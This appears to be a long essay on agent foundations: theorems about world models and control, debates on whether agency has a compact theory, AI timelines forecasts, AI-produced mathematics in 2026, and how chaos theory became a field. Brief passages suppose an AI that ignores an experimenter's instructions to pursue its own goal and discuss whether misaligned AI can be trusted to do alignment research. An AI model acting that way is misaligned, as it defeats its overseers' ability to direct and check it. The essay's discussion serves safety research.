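Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum is easy to formalise, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but biologists can't write a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's more basic traits. It depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Thick fur helps a fox in the Arctic but would harm it in the Sahara. Realists about rationality expect intelligence to be more like momentum, so they find it natural to believe in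 an ideal decision theory. Ngo leaned towards fitness because intelligence is messy in every case people can examine, including human brains, animal brains and neural networks.

Ngo later separated two questions he had treated as one: how lawlike the best description of working intelligence will be, and whether intelligence has a well-defined limit, called perfect rationality. A concept can be useful without such a limit. Biologists can say one mouse is fitter than another, but Ngo did not think it made sense to talk about a perfectly fit mouse. He therefore doubted that ideal agents such as AIXI were the right place to start.

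Demski replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that this was no reason to stop looking for a theory. Fitness is part of a successful theory, evolution by natural selection, which biologists have built on. For example, kin selection uses fitness to explain why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. Demski would be glad to find the equivalent for agents. He also thought Ngo had misread the field's work on ideal agents. He said that researchers inherited the ideal of perfect rationality from decision theory, and that much of their work, including logical induction, tries to make it more realistic.

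Vanessa Kosoy argued that we should expect a simple theory. A general theory of planets is much simpler than a full description of the Earth, and a theory of intelligence could likewise be simple even though every particular brain is complicated. She added that rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics, because people need it to discover physics. Ngo replied that people can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, although mathematics is far more complex than the game. This is a good answer to her second argument, since a tool can be more complicated than the thing people use it on. Her point about planets is stronger, because the complexity of particular agents leaves open whether anything short and interesting is true of all of them.

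Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was more concerned with whether such a theory would be useful. A programmer can add two numbers in Python without thinking about circuits, because the layers underneath almost never fail. Shah argued that only a theory this precise can support many layers built on top of it. An imprecise theory supports conclusions mainly about closely related things. For example, doctors who understand evolution can warn against overusing antibiotics. He expected theories of embedded agents to remain imprecise, and real AI systems to be at least two levels removed from them.

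Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, replied that engineers can build reliable things from unreliable parts. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because its designers allowed for failures. A theory of agents with margins of error could support further layers in the same way. Shah said he would be surprised if those margins were narrow enough to be useful.

Shah and Ngo were therefore making different claims. Agency could have a compact theory that is too remote from real AI systems to make them safer. Ngo has since adopted a view very close to the one he was criticising. But the best evidence on whether a theory exists comes from theorems about what capable agents must have in common.

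### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), published a theorem under an ambitious title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Their regulator observes the state of a system and responds so as to make the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that among the regulators that do this best, the simplest always gives the same response to the same state. Its response is therefore a function of the state, and they called any such function a model.

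This is a very weak sense of "model". An awning left open all year keeps a terrace dry in any weather. Its position is a constant function of the weather, so it satisfies the theorem, but nobody could learn anything about the weather by looking at it. People also cite a version of the theorem about agents that must infer the state from what they observe. That version shows only that some optimal policy builds a model first, and a simpler policy without one might do equally well.

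John Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding a delay and a variety of tasks. His regulator receives data about the system and must store what it needs in memory before it learns which task it faces. Suppose a machine reads a barometer today and must decide tomorrow whether to buy a ticket that pays \$1 if it rains. If the ticket always costs 50 cents, the machine needs to remember only whether rain is more likely than not. If the price could be anything from zero to a dollar, it has to remember the probability of rain. For any two probabilities there is a price between them at which one calls for buying and the other doesn't, so a machine that stored both the same way would sometimes choose wrongly.

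In general, if the later tasks are varied enough for every difference in the probabilities to matter, the memory must contain everything that can be inferred about the system from the data. If it stores nothing unnecessary, it contains only that information. Such a memory is much closer to what people mean by a model, but the result applies only to agents that perform as well as possible.

### How much an agent can control without information

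Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a bound that also covers agents that are far from perfect. They first stated it in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) and derived it again in a longer paper. A controller takes a system in an uncertain starting state $X$, chooses an action $C$ and leaves the system in a final state $X'$. Its success is the amount of uncertainty it removes, measured by Shannon's entropy: $\Delta H = H(X) - H(X')$. A blind controller acts without any information about the starting state, like earplugs that block whatever sound arrives. Noise-cancelling headphones first listen to the sound and then produce its inverse. The bound is

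$$\Delta H \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;C)$$

Here $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the most uncertainty any blind controller could remove, and $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information between the starting state and the action, the number of bits someone could learn about that state by seeing the action.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* with a bit that the controller can only flip or leave alone. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is one bit. A blind controller can always flip it, never flip it or toss a coin to decide, but the result is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so no uncertainty is removed. A controller that can read the bit flips it only if it is 1. The result is then always 0, so the controller has used one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty.

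A controller with a faulty sensor removes less entropy. If the sensor is right 90% of the time, the final bit is 0 with 90% probability, and its entropy is 0.47 bits. The controller has removed 0.53 bits, which is equal to the information the sensor provides.

The proof relies on the fact that once a controller has taken a reading, it acts blind on the remaining uncertainty. On average, $H(X) - I(X;C)$ bits remain after the reading, and acting blind can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ of them. To cover every possible reading, $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ must be the most a blind controller could remove from any starting distribution, not just the actual one.

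This makes the bound weaker than it first looks. In a game from *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025), a computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits, and a player types in a string. If the two match, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise it prints its own string. The best blind player removes only about 0.06 of the five bits of uncertainty, and a player who sees the first digit removes about 0.15. But if the computer chose only between 00000 and 11111, a blind player could remove a whole bit by typing 11111, because the computer would always print 00000. $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is therefore one bit for the original game too, and we can't infer from the bound that the player who removed 0.15 bits had seen anything. A player who removes all five bits must have had at least four bits of information.

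Mutual information is also a weaker condition than having a world model. A player who saw all five digits and typed the opposite of each would put five bits of information into the action but remove no uncertainty. And a low-entropy outcome may not achieve the goal. A thermostat that reliably held a bedroom at 50°C would remove as much uncertainty about the temperature as one that held it equally steady at 20°C.

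### What competent agents must know about their world

Two later results come closer to describing a world model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study agents that keep performing well after their environment changes. Suppose an automatic gardener waters the lawn unless a barometer indicates that rain is coming. If someone jams the barometer, a gardener that adapts well stops relying on it. If the climate becomes wetter, it waters less often. These responses show that the gardener's behaviour reflects how air pressure causes both the rain and the reading. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's losses stay small across a large enough set of such changes, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its choices. The model is exact if the agent is optimal.

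*General agents contain world models* extends the idea to agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote it partly in answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, its rules never change, and an agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent can see the current state and acts deterministically. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

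Their method asks the agent to choose between goals that cannot both succeed. Suppose a robot's attempts to climb a step succeed with an unknown probability. An experimenter tells it to try 100 times, and to press a left button first if it is aiming for at most 60 successes or a right button if it is aiming for more than 60. The experimenter then repeats the question with other numbers. If the robot switches buttons at around 70, it is acting as if each attempt has a 70% chance of success. Doing this for every state and action yields a complete model of the environment's rules, with an error of at most

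$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and $\hat P$ is the estimate. For an event with a 50% chance and goals of 1,001 steps, an agent that does at least 90% as well as possible must encode the probability to within 2.4 percentage points. Even an agent that manages only 10% of the best possible success rate must encode it to within about 7 points, because long sequences leave little room for ignorance.

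The agent's model can miss rare events. If an event has a 0.1% chance of happening, the bound allows the better of these agents an error of 0.15 percentage points, so it could treat the event as impossible. The paper also proves that no method can recover a useful model from the behaviour of an agent that chooses each action only for its immediate result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that act partly at random and to agents that see only part of their environment.

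### What the theorems leave undecided

These theorems are good evidence that capable agents have something in common, whatever they are made of. Except for the original good regulator theorem, each shows that some kind of success requires information about the world. They also count against the most pessimistic version of the view that intelligence is like fitness, which says that nothing short and general is true of agents.

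These results don't settle which concepts a theory should be built from. The result of Richens and his colleagues comes closest, because it shows that two competent agents in the same environment must encode nearly the same probabilities. But this holds only after a researcher has decided what counts as a state. One person might describe a city's traffic by the position of every car and another by the average speed on each road, and the theorem applies equally to both if they meet its assumptions. Natural latents are an attempt to identify the right description. AI researchers also use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists models that predict how an environment changes, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and these work at different levels of abstraction.

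A bigger gap concerns goals. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from behaviour and a world model. Richens and his colleagues derive the world model from behaviour and a goal. Each method needs two of the three, but someone faced with an unfamiliar AI may know only its behaviour. Their theorem would not cover an AI that ignored the experimenter's instructions because it had a goal of its own. None of these theorems defines a preference or the boundary between an agent and its environment.

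Limits of this kind can still lead to basic concepts. In 1824 Sadi Carnot argued that no heat engine working between two given temperatures can exceed a certain efficiency, whatever its design. Rudolf Clausius later developed the concept of entropy from this limit, and entropy became central to thermodynamics. Something similar could happen with agents if several of these bounds turned out to concern the same quantity. One is stated in bits, another in terms of causal relationships, and a third in terms of the probabilities of moving between states. Nobody has yet found a single quantity that underlies them all.

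### Reasons to doubt that one theory covers every agent

Computer science provides some support for Cole Wyeth's doubt that bounded agents share one elegant theory. The obvious way to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications. Volker Strassen published a method in 1969 that takes about $n^{2.81}$, which reduces the number from 1.07 billion to 282 million for matrices with 1,024 rows. Later methods lower the exponent to about 2.4 but are far more complicated. A commenter on Ngo's essay concluded that algorithms "don't get simpler as they get better". If so, an agent under pressure to save time might become a large collection of special tricks.

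Kosoy answered that the theory of a class of problems can be simple even if the best solutions are not. Computer scientists can prove that some problems are easy and others hard without knowing the fastest method for each. She hopes for a theory of agents that similarly shows which guarantees are possible and leaves the details to engineers. The theorems on information and world models are fairly close to what she hopes for, since they set limits without describing a design.

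Another critic argues that agency is not a natural kind, meaning a category that exists in the world whether or not people find it useful. The critic compares this to Derek Parfit's view that questions about whether someone is the same person over time are really questions about other facts, such as memory and psychological continuity. The critic thinks that calling something an agent is a convenient summary of how it maintains its boundary, processes information and represents itself, and that this summary works well for people but may mislead when applied to AI. The critic mainly worries that people who treat agency as a natural kind come to see utility maximisation as its true form and dismiss every real agent as an imperfect version of it.

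One person replied that the critic had not said what a natural kind is. They argued that if the test is usefulness in science, agency does about as well as many concepts in biology, and that a stricter test might rule those out too. They also thought that expected utility was a theory of rationality and not central to agency, so criticizing it did little to undermine the concept of agency. Another person said that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any organism that can move, sense and handle things, even if the organism is a loose collection of habits and rules of thumb. The critic conceded that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either, and that the focus on expected utility might have been misplaced.

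I think the objections refute the claim that agency is merely a construct, but part of the critic's view survives, because agency could be a real pattern and still consist of several features that don't always occur together. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant counted a nematode worm, an ant swarm and Amazon as agents, rejected evolution, and was undecided about a thermostat. They called agents "an empirical cluster" and did not expect a sharp definition. Another participant argued that the boundary between an agent and its surroundings exists only in an observer's model. Someone pointed out in reply that the bonds within a chair are much stronger than those between the chair and the floor, however one describes them. Boundaries can therefore be objective and still be a matter of degree.

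Different sciences also disagree about which things are agents. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) gives the example of a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A control theorist counts it as an agent in a minimal sense, because feedback in each of its tubes keeps correcting towards a target. A developmental biologist may see many small agents that coordinate to form a larger one. A cognitive scientist would probably say it isn't an agent at all, because it has no memory system or representation of a goal. Economists often require more of an agent than control theorists do. Evolutionary biologists model bacteria that resist an antibiotic together by assuming that successful strategies simply spread, whereas behavioural economists might assume that each player reasons a few steps about what the others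 will do.

These models lead to different predictions. In the control theorist's model, a slime mould corrects disturbances but learns nothing from one maze to the next, while in the biologist's it can adapt to disturbances it has never encountered. Hallgren concludes that scientists choose whichever features of agency help them predict the system they are studying, and that no single model is the correct one.

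Variety of this sort is weaker evidence against a compact theory than it seems. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure for some purposes and by its moving molecules for others, and they can derive much of the first description from the second. The sciences of agency have few derivations like that. If researchers keep failing to find them, the case against a single theory will become much stronger.

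### Several theories for several aspects of agency

The evidence so far fits an outcome between one compact theory and none. Researchers might end up with one theory of how agents form concepts, another of how they learn and choose under uncertainty, and a third of how groups of agents act together. Each could be precise in its area, and a few general limits, such as the Touchette–Lloyd bound, would apply to all three.

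Whether this would count as a paradigm depends on the standard used. It would meet Altair's loose standard if people agreed on which methods solved which problems. It could also meet Dovetail's stricter standard, which requires generally agreed concepts, theories and methods but not a single theory. It would fail Elizabeth's test, because no single solution would explain problems that had seemed unrelated. It could meet Kuhn's narrow sense, which requires solved problems that others can imitate, because each theory could have its own.

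The harder condition is for researchers to know where each theory applies and how to use one theory's results in another. Aeronautical engineers, for example, use separate theories for airflow, the strength of materials and automatic control, and they know that the air pressure calculated with the first becomes a load on the wing in the second. Without such connections, agent foundations would split into several subjects, each perhaps with its own paradigm.

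For AI safety, the connections between the theories may matter more than the separate theories. Whether an AI's successor will keep the original AI's goal depends on how the successor represents the world, how it makes decisions and whether the original AI has good reason to trust it. Even with a successful theory of each, the question could stay open if nobody knew how a goal stated in one AI's concepts should carry over into another's.

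## Whether there is time, and what AI mathematicians change

Even if agency has a theory, or several that fit together, people may not find it in time to use it. Researchers studying electricity took more than 30 years after the invention of the Leyden jar to stop arguing about first principles, and logicians took 20 years after Hilbert and Ackermann posed their problem to agree on what a computation is. Agent foundations has had twelve years since MIRI published its agenda. Many forecasters now expect that, within a few years, AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. If such AI helps to build much more powerful systems, a theory that arrives in 2040 will be too late to make those systems safe. Soares and Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion by 2024, when MIRI closed its agent foundations team.

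### How much time forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects there to be very little time. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means a company would rather keep its AIs and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

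Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thinks Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the group's forecasting methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

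The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. The median date for superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, was 2047.

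Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than outperforming people in every office job. But beating top experts at virtually everything is harder than what the institute described, so the two groups do disagree. The survey is also older than METR's estimate, and progress was already outpacing its forecasts. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would manage software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. This record favours the shorter forecasts, although someone who underestimated progress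 in software could still be right about every other occupation.

If 2050 is about right, agent foundations has roughly as long as logicians took to get from Hilbert and Ackermann's problem to an accepted definition, but if the AI Futures Project is right, it has about a year. A researcher who finds the shorter forecast more likely might still choose to prepare for the longer one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends multiplying each scenario's probability by how much good the work would do in it. By that rule, someone who gives short timelines an 80% chance should still prepare for long ones if their work would do more than four times as much good there.

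### Handing unfinished theories to AI

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that theoretical work is worth doing even if timelines are short, because AIs doing research could finish theories that people would need decades to complete. People can direct these AIs better in areas they already partly understand, so even a very incomplete agenda is useful as a prompt. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory, since work on interpreting or controlling current models is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

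For AI mathematicians to help agent foundations, AI must become good at theoretical research some time before it becomes too dangerous to use. Somebody also has to assign it the work, and people need some way to trust or check what it produces.

Nikola Jurkovic doubted that anyone would assign the work. He argued that if the leaders of AI companies don't respect an agenda, their AI researchers probably won't pursue it, so theorists should put much of their effort into credibility and a widely accepted account of how the work would help. John Wentworth replied that companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best, and outsiders can prompt those models as they like. He thought theorists should instead learn to use AI researchers well. Thane Ruthenis was less sure that this access would last. If progress speeds up, a 90-day lead could become as large as the gap between GPT-2 and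 GPT-4, which OpenAI released four years apart.

djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that an Anthropic employee proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the help of internal Claude models. This gives some support to Ruthenis's worry that the best research tools may stay inside the companies. Even with better access to those tools, Lucas Teixeira noted, AI also speeds up the development of more powerful AI, so finishing a theory sooner does not help if the danger arrives sooner still.

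Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, estimated that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. It also takes time away from work on existing systems or on policy. It could even do harm, because an agenda built on a mistaken idea might lead AI researchers to pursue that idea further. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who already work on theory would like an argument for continuing. This suspicion is a reason to examine Nesov's premises closely, but it does not show that any of them is false.

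The most serious objection to using AI for this research is about trust. A commenter called Haiku wrote that the AI that people want to use is itself misaligned. Agent foundations is partly an attempt to find out when an AI deserves trust, so people who hand the research over may have to trust the AI before they have the theory that would justify it. Checking the AI's work can avoid some of this circularity. Another commenter concluded that if AI assistance is coming soon, a way to verify an approach is one of the most valuable things to develop now. A computer can check a proof no matter who wrote it, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a definition of "goal" captures what people intended.

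Wentworth has said that his group's current decisions are basically the same whether or not AI later speeds up the research. The group wants to understand the core of agency, and it would start in the same place either way. For researchers like him, Nesov's argument is a reason to carry on. Jurkovic's advice would change their daily work. For example, they would postpone projects that need a lot of programming until AI makes programming easy.

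### The mathematics AI produced in 2026

AI can now do at least one part of the job that Nesov had in mind. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts fully solve 63% of the 372 and solve special cases of another 27%. Complete, computer-checkable Lean proofs exist for 42%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so the model mostly proved or disproved general statements by argument.

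One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how well a computer can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. One such problem is Max Cut, where the goal is to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s gets at least about 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

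The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes her first reactions to the paper. She found it so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. She asked Astra, an OpenAI model, for two properties of the paper's main construction, and Astra put them together from claims scattered through the text. The proof uses a completely new code, meaning a redundant way of writing information that makes errors detectable. She called it "alien craziness" and still suspected that a more natural code might work.

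In the few months before December, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. djbinder sees no precedent for this in the history of science.

Nearly all these problems had precise statements before anyone gave them to an AI. Subhash Khot formulated the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, and researchers had worked out much of what would follow from it well before 2026. Aaronson wrote that everyone who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems" now faced the same situation as Moshkovitz. When a statement was imprecise, a person often had to fix it first. Paul Erdős sometimes stated his problems ambiguously, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of them, worked out the most sensible version of each one (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

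Agent foundations has much more of this repair work left to do. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in Lean matched the original problems. They were not very worried about one result on the Riemann zeta function, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition of the function from Lean's standard library. A theorem about whether an AI's successor keeps its goal has no standard definition to use, because researchers have not agreed on what a goal is.

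Another of the October results shows that a solver can sometimes do without a definition that people wanted. Since 1970 mathematicians have known that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They hoped to prove the same for fractions by finding a certain kind of formula that defines the whole numbers in terms of fractions, but nobody could find one. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's 62-page proof does not need one. This approach is excellent for settling a fixed problem. In agent foundations, however, the missing definition is often what researchers are trying to find, so they could not use a proof that avoided it.

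### Whether AI can find good definitions

Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, argues that definitions are often the hard part of mathematics too. He is a mathematician who left academic research to found a machine learning company, and he once generalised the axioms of a specialised branch of algebra. With the new definitions, his main theorem took only a few pages to prove, and he later used one of the definitions to settle a classical conjecture. Mathematicians credited him mostly for settling the conjecture, although he considers the definitions the better work.

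He thinks this reward system used to work well. Solving a famous problem usually required a new concept, so the solution was good evidence that the concept was valuable. He also quotes the Fields medalist Peter Scholze, who thinks people cannot find the right definitions by pure thought and need problems that force a new concept on them. An AI that solves a problem without an intelligible concept breaks this connection between solving problems and finding valuable concepts.

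The evidence on whether AI produces concepts has changed during 2026. In February a group of mathematicians released ten research questions, and AI systems solved between six and eight of them. Daniel Litt, whose assessment Bessis quotes, observed that human authors often develop useful new objects and terms, while the models "usually just plow ahead". The October proofs include at least two new objects: the code that surprised Moshkovitz and a new sieve (a method for picking out numbers such as primes) in a paper on the zeta function. So Litt's observation now has exceptions among the best models.

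But agent foundations needs definitions that other people find useful for problems they were not designed for, and two months is too short to tell whether a device that works in one proof meets that standard. Some of the model's success came from applying people's existing concepts to new problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. The model had used it in "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that Sauer thought could not be further apart.

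This kind of transfer could help agent foundations a lot. Cole Wyeth had to rediscover imprecise probability before he could connect it to AIXI. With a model trained on both subjects, he might have found the connection on the first day.

In some work with AI, nobody can say whether the judgement came from the people or the model. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a list of open problems, declined to credit AI with one solution because the people who wrote it could not clearly separate their own reasoning from the model's. One of them said people had made some of the most important decisions.

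Good judgement may not remain scarce for long. The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend partly on "research taste", skill at choosing what to work on. When Lifland and colleagues fit their model to METR's estimate, AI matches the taste of a median researcher by September 2026 in the median run. This is an inference from a model, and it concerns AI research, where researchers eventually learn from experiments whether a choice was good. A theorist who picks the wrong definition of an agent may not find out for years.

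### AI in agent foundations so far

The few published reports from people in agent foundations describe AI as a useful assistant. In *AI for Agent Foundations etc.?* (March 2026), a LessWrong user called Valentine asked whether anyone was using AI for this kind of theory. A research partner of David Lorell, presumably Wentworth, answered that Lorell tried to hand something to a language model about once a day, and that the models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", for finding known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combined a few of these into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel they were almost always useless, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

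Someone later asked whether two newer models, Fable and Sol, were any different, and was told that they were definitely better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that it was not yet clear whether they were better at new theory. By then Claude Code, a programming tool, had greatly sped up the group's coding, although its taste was mediocre. *LLMs for Alignment Research* had described a similar contrast in earlier models. If a model writes bad code, a person can keep pointing out the faults until the program runs, but the faults in a bad definition are harder to see.

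The work collected under *Agent foundations* up to September 2026 includes three papers by Vanessa Kosoy on predicting sequences and a new algorithm by Wyeth. No title mentions a result found by AI, but titles rarely mention an author's tools, and all this work appeared before OpenAI's October release. The field may therefore already be using AI more than the titles suggest, or may soon use it more.

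### Faster tests and a flood of theorems

Cheap proofs could help a lot with testing definitions. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's results used \$100 to \$1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total including failures is about \$1,000 to \$11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. Those were major open problems, and the immediate consequences of a new definition should usually be easier to prove.

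Suppose Alex Altair proposes a definition of optimisation. An AI could work out whether it covers a ball rolling downhill or a gas at equilibrium, and then search for stranger systems that meet the definition. A search like this might have quickly found Ackermann's function, which ruled out an early definition of computation. People would still have to judge whether each system should count. Mathematicians could tell at once that Ackermann's function should count as computable, but researchers still disagree about whether bacteria should count.

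AI could also look for theorems that connect rival definitions. No theorem yet connects natural latents with infra-Bayesianism, for example, so finding one would be valuable. It would probably not persuade everyone that either theory is right. Church proved that two definitions of computation agreed, but Gödel was not convinced until he saw Turing's analysis of a human clerk.

The opposite danger is that a badly chosen definition can still have any number of true theorems about it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argue that human attention is limited, and that a result does not become shared knowledge until others have read, criticised and absorbed it. Aaronson is more hopeful about the same manuscripts, because he thinks mathematicians who understood their ideas could do all sorts of new things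 with them. In both views, human understanding is the bottleneck. Agent foundations has far fewer readers than mathematics, and each formalism can take a reader a year to learn.

AI-written theorems could also push the field towards questions that are already precise. Wyeth and Marcus Hutter left open whether their joint AIXI would choose the actions that keep it from learning a simple rule, and an AI could start on that problem today. Nobody has defined what counts as an extreme measure for an agent sent to buy milk, so an AI could not start on that question in the same way. Approaches with well-posed problems would grow faster, whether or not they are the right ones.

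De Langhe and Greiff's model, in which researchers are drawn to schools with a large share of the field's output, illustrates how strong this effect could be. In an example with two schools of equal output, a researcher scores each school by adding a preference (0.8 for the first, 0.5 for the second) to 0.75 times its share of output. The researcher works in the first school, which scores 1.18 against 0.88. If AI then multiplies the second school's output by ten, that school has 91% of the total and scores 1.18 against 0.87, so the researcher switches even though nobody has learned anything about which school is right.

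Researchers don't have to publish every theorem an AI can prove, though. They can use AI to test twenty definitions in private and write about only the one that survives. The flood becomes likely if funders and colleagues keep taking a hard theorem to show that an idea is good, as mathematicians used to. Funders and colleagues could instead give the same AI the same problems under two rival definitions and see which lets it solve more of them with shorter proofs. Bessis's experience suggests that a good definition would do well. A bad one could also do well if its author had built the answers into it, so somebody else should choose the problems.

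If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will soon propose many of the definitions as well. An AI might, for example, offer a definition of keeping a goal, with a Lean proof that its successor will satisfy that definition. Lean can check the proof, but people would still have to decide whether they would be content with every successor that meets the definition, and they could not simply take the AI's word for it.

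## What the transition would look like in practice

Even if people or AI systems find a good theory of agents, other researchers still have to learn it, teach it and use it before the field has a paradigm. Altair and Elizabeth Van Nostrand chose to study chaos theory to find out how that happens. Altair thought it resembled agent foundations, since people in both fields seem to judge a framework more by whether it clears up their confusion than by what it predicts. Van Nostrand liked that this process is still under way in chaos theory. People are still surprised that the same ideas apply to the weather and a dripping tap, but they are no longer surprised by how much plate tectonics explains. She admitted that the choice was risky, because chaos may turn out not to be a natural subject.

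### How chaos became a subject

A chaotic system follows exact rules, with no element of chance, but never settles into a repeating pattern, and tiny differences in how it starts soon become large. The standard example is a rule for the size of an animal population, where $x_n$ is the population in year $n$ as a fraction of the largest possible one, and $a$ measures how fast the animals breed:

$$x_{n+1} = a\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

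When $a$ is 2.8, the population settles at about 0.64. At 3.2 it alternates between 0.51 and 0.80, and at 3.5 it cycles through four values. The cycle keeps doubling in length as $a$ rises to about 3.57, where chaos begins. At $a = 4$, a small error in the starting value doubles each year on average. Counting the animals a thousand times more accurately would therefore extend a useful forecast by only about ten years, since $2^{10} = 1024$.

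Henri Poincaré understood this kind of sensitivity by the early 20th century, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), such early work never grew into a sustained field. *Blindspots of empiricism in the discovery of chaos theory* (Park, 2026) dates the founding to the 1960s and 1970s. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reduced a model of a heated fluid to three equations and showed that their solutions did not seem to repeat. In 1971 David Ruelle and Floris Takens, who did not know of Lorenz's work, suggested that turbulence comes from what they called a strange attractor, a set of states that a system approaches and then wanders through without repeating. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke introduced the name "chaos" in 1975. A history by Letellier and other participants credits the name with drawing scientists' attention to this kind of behaviour.

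These people worked in different professions and often missed one another's results. According to *Writing the History of Dynamical Systems and Chaos* (Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico, 2002), Li and Yorke rediscovered a special case of a theorem that a mathematician in Kiev had published in 1964. The Finnish mathematician P. J. Myrberg had described the doubling cycles by 1963, mostly in a Finnish journal that few people read.

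An experiment brought several groups together before any theory did. In a Rayleigh–Bénard cell, a thin layer of fluid sits above a heater and begins to circulate when the heat is strong enough. By the early 1970s four groups were studying it for their own reasons: specialists in fluids, physicists who worked on phase transitions (such as melting), physicists who worked on plasmas and liquid crystals, and a school of chemists in Brussels. All four met in Brussels in 1973, and nobody there mentioned Ruelle and Takens's paper. Two years later, people discussed it at four conferences. At one of them, in Dijon, the physicist Paul Martin was the first to present the work of Lorenz, of Ruelle and Takens, and of the biologist Robert May as different accounts of how turbulence begins. In November 1977 a conference in New York brought together mathematicians, physicists, chemists, biologists and economists.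 Its proceedings list 74 authors, and the audience gave Lorenz an ovation for his 1963 paper.

Mitchell Feigenbaum, a physicist at Los Alamos, then found a number that experimenters could look for. In the population rule, the cycle doubles when $a$ passes 3, 3.4495, 3.5441 and 3.5644. The gaps between these values are 0.4495, 0.0946 and 0.0203, so the first is 4.75 times the second and the second is 4.66 times the third. As the doublings continue, this ratio approaches 4.669. Feigenbaum found the same limit for a large class of other rules. A physicist who sees a system doubling its cycles can therefore predict roughly where the next doubling will come without knowing the system's equations.

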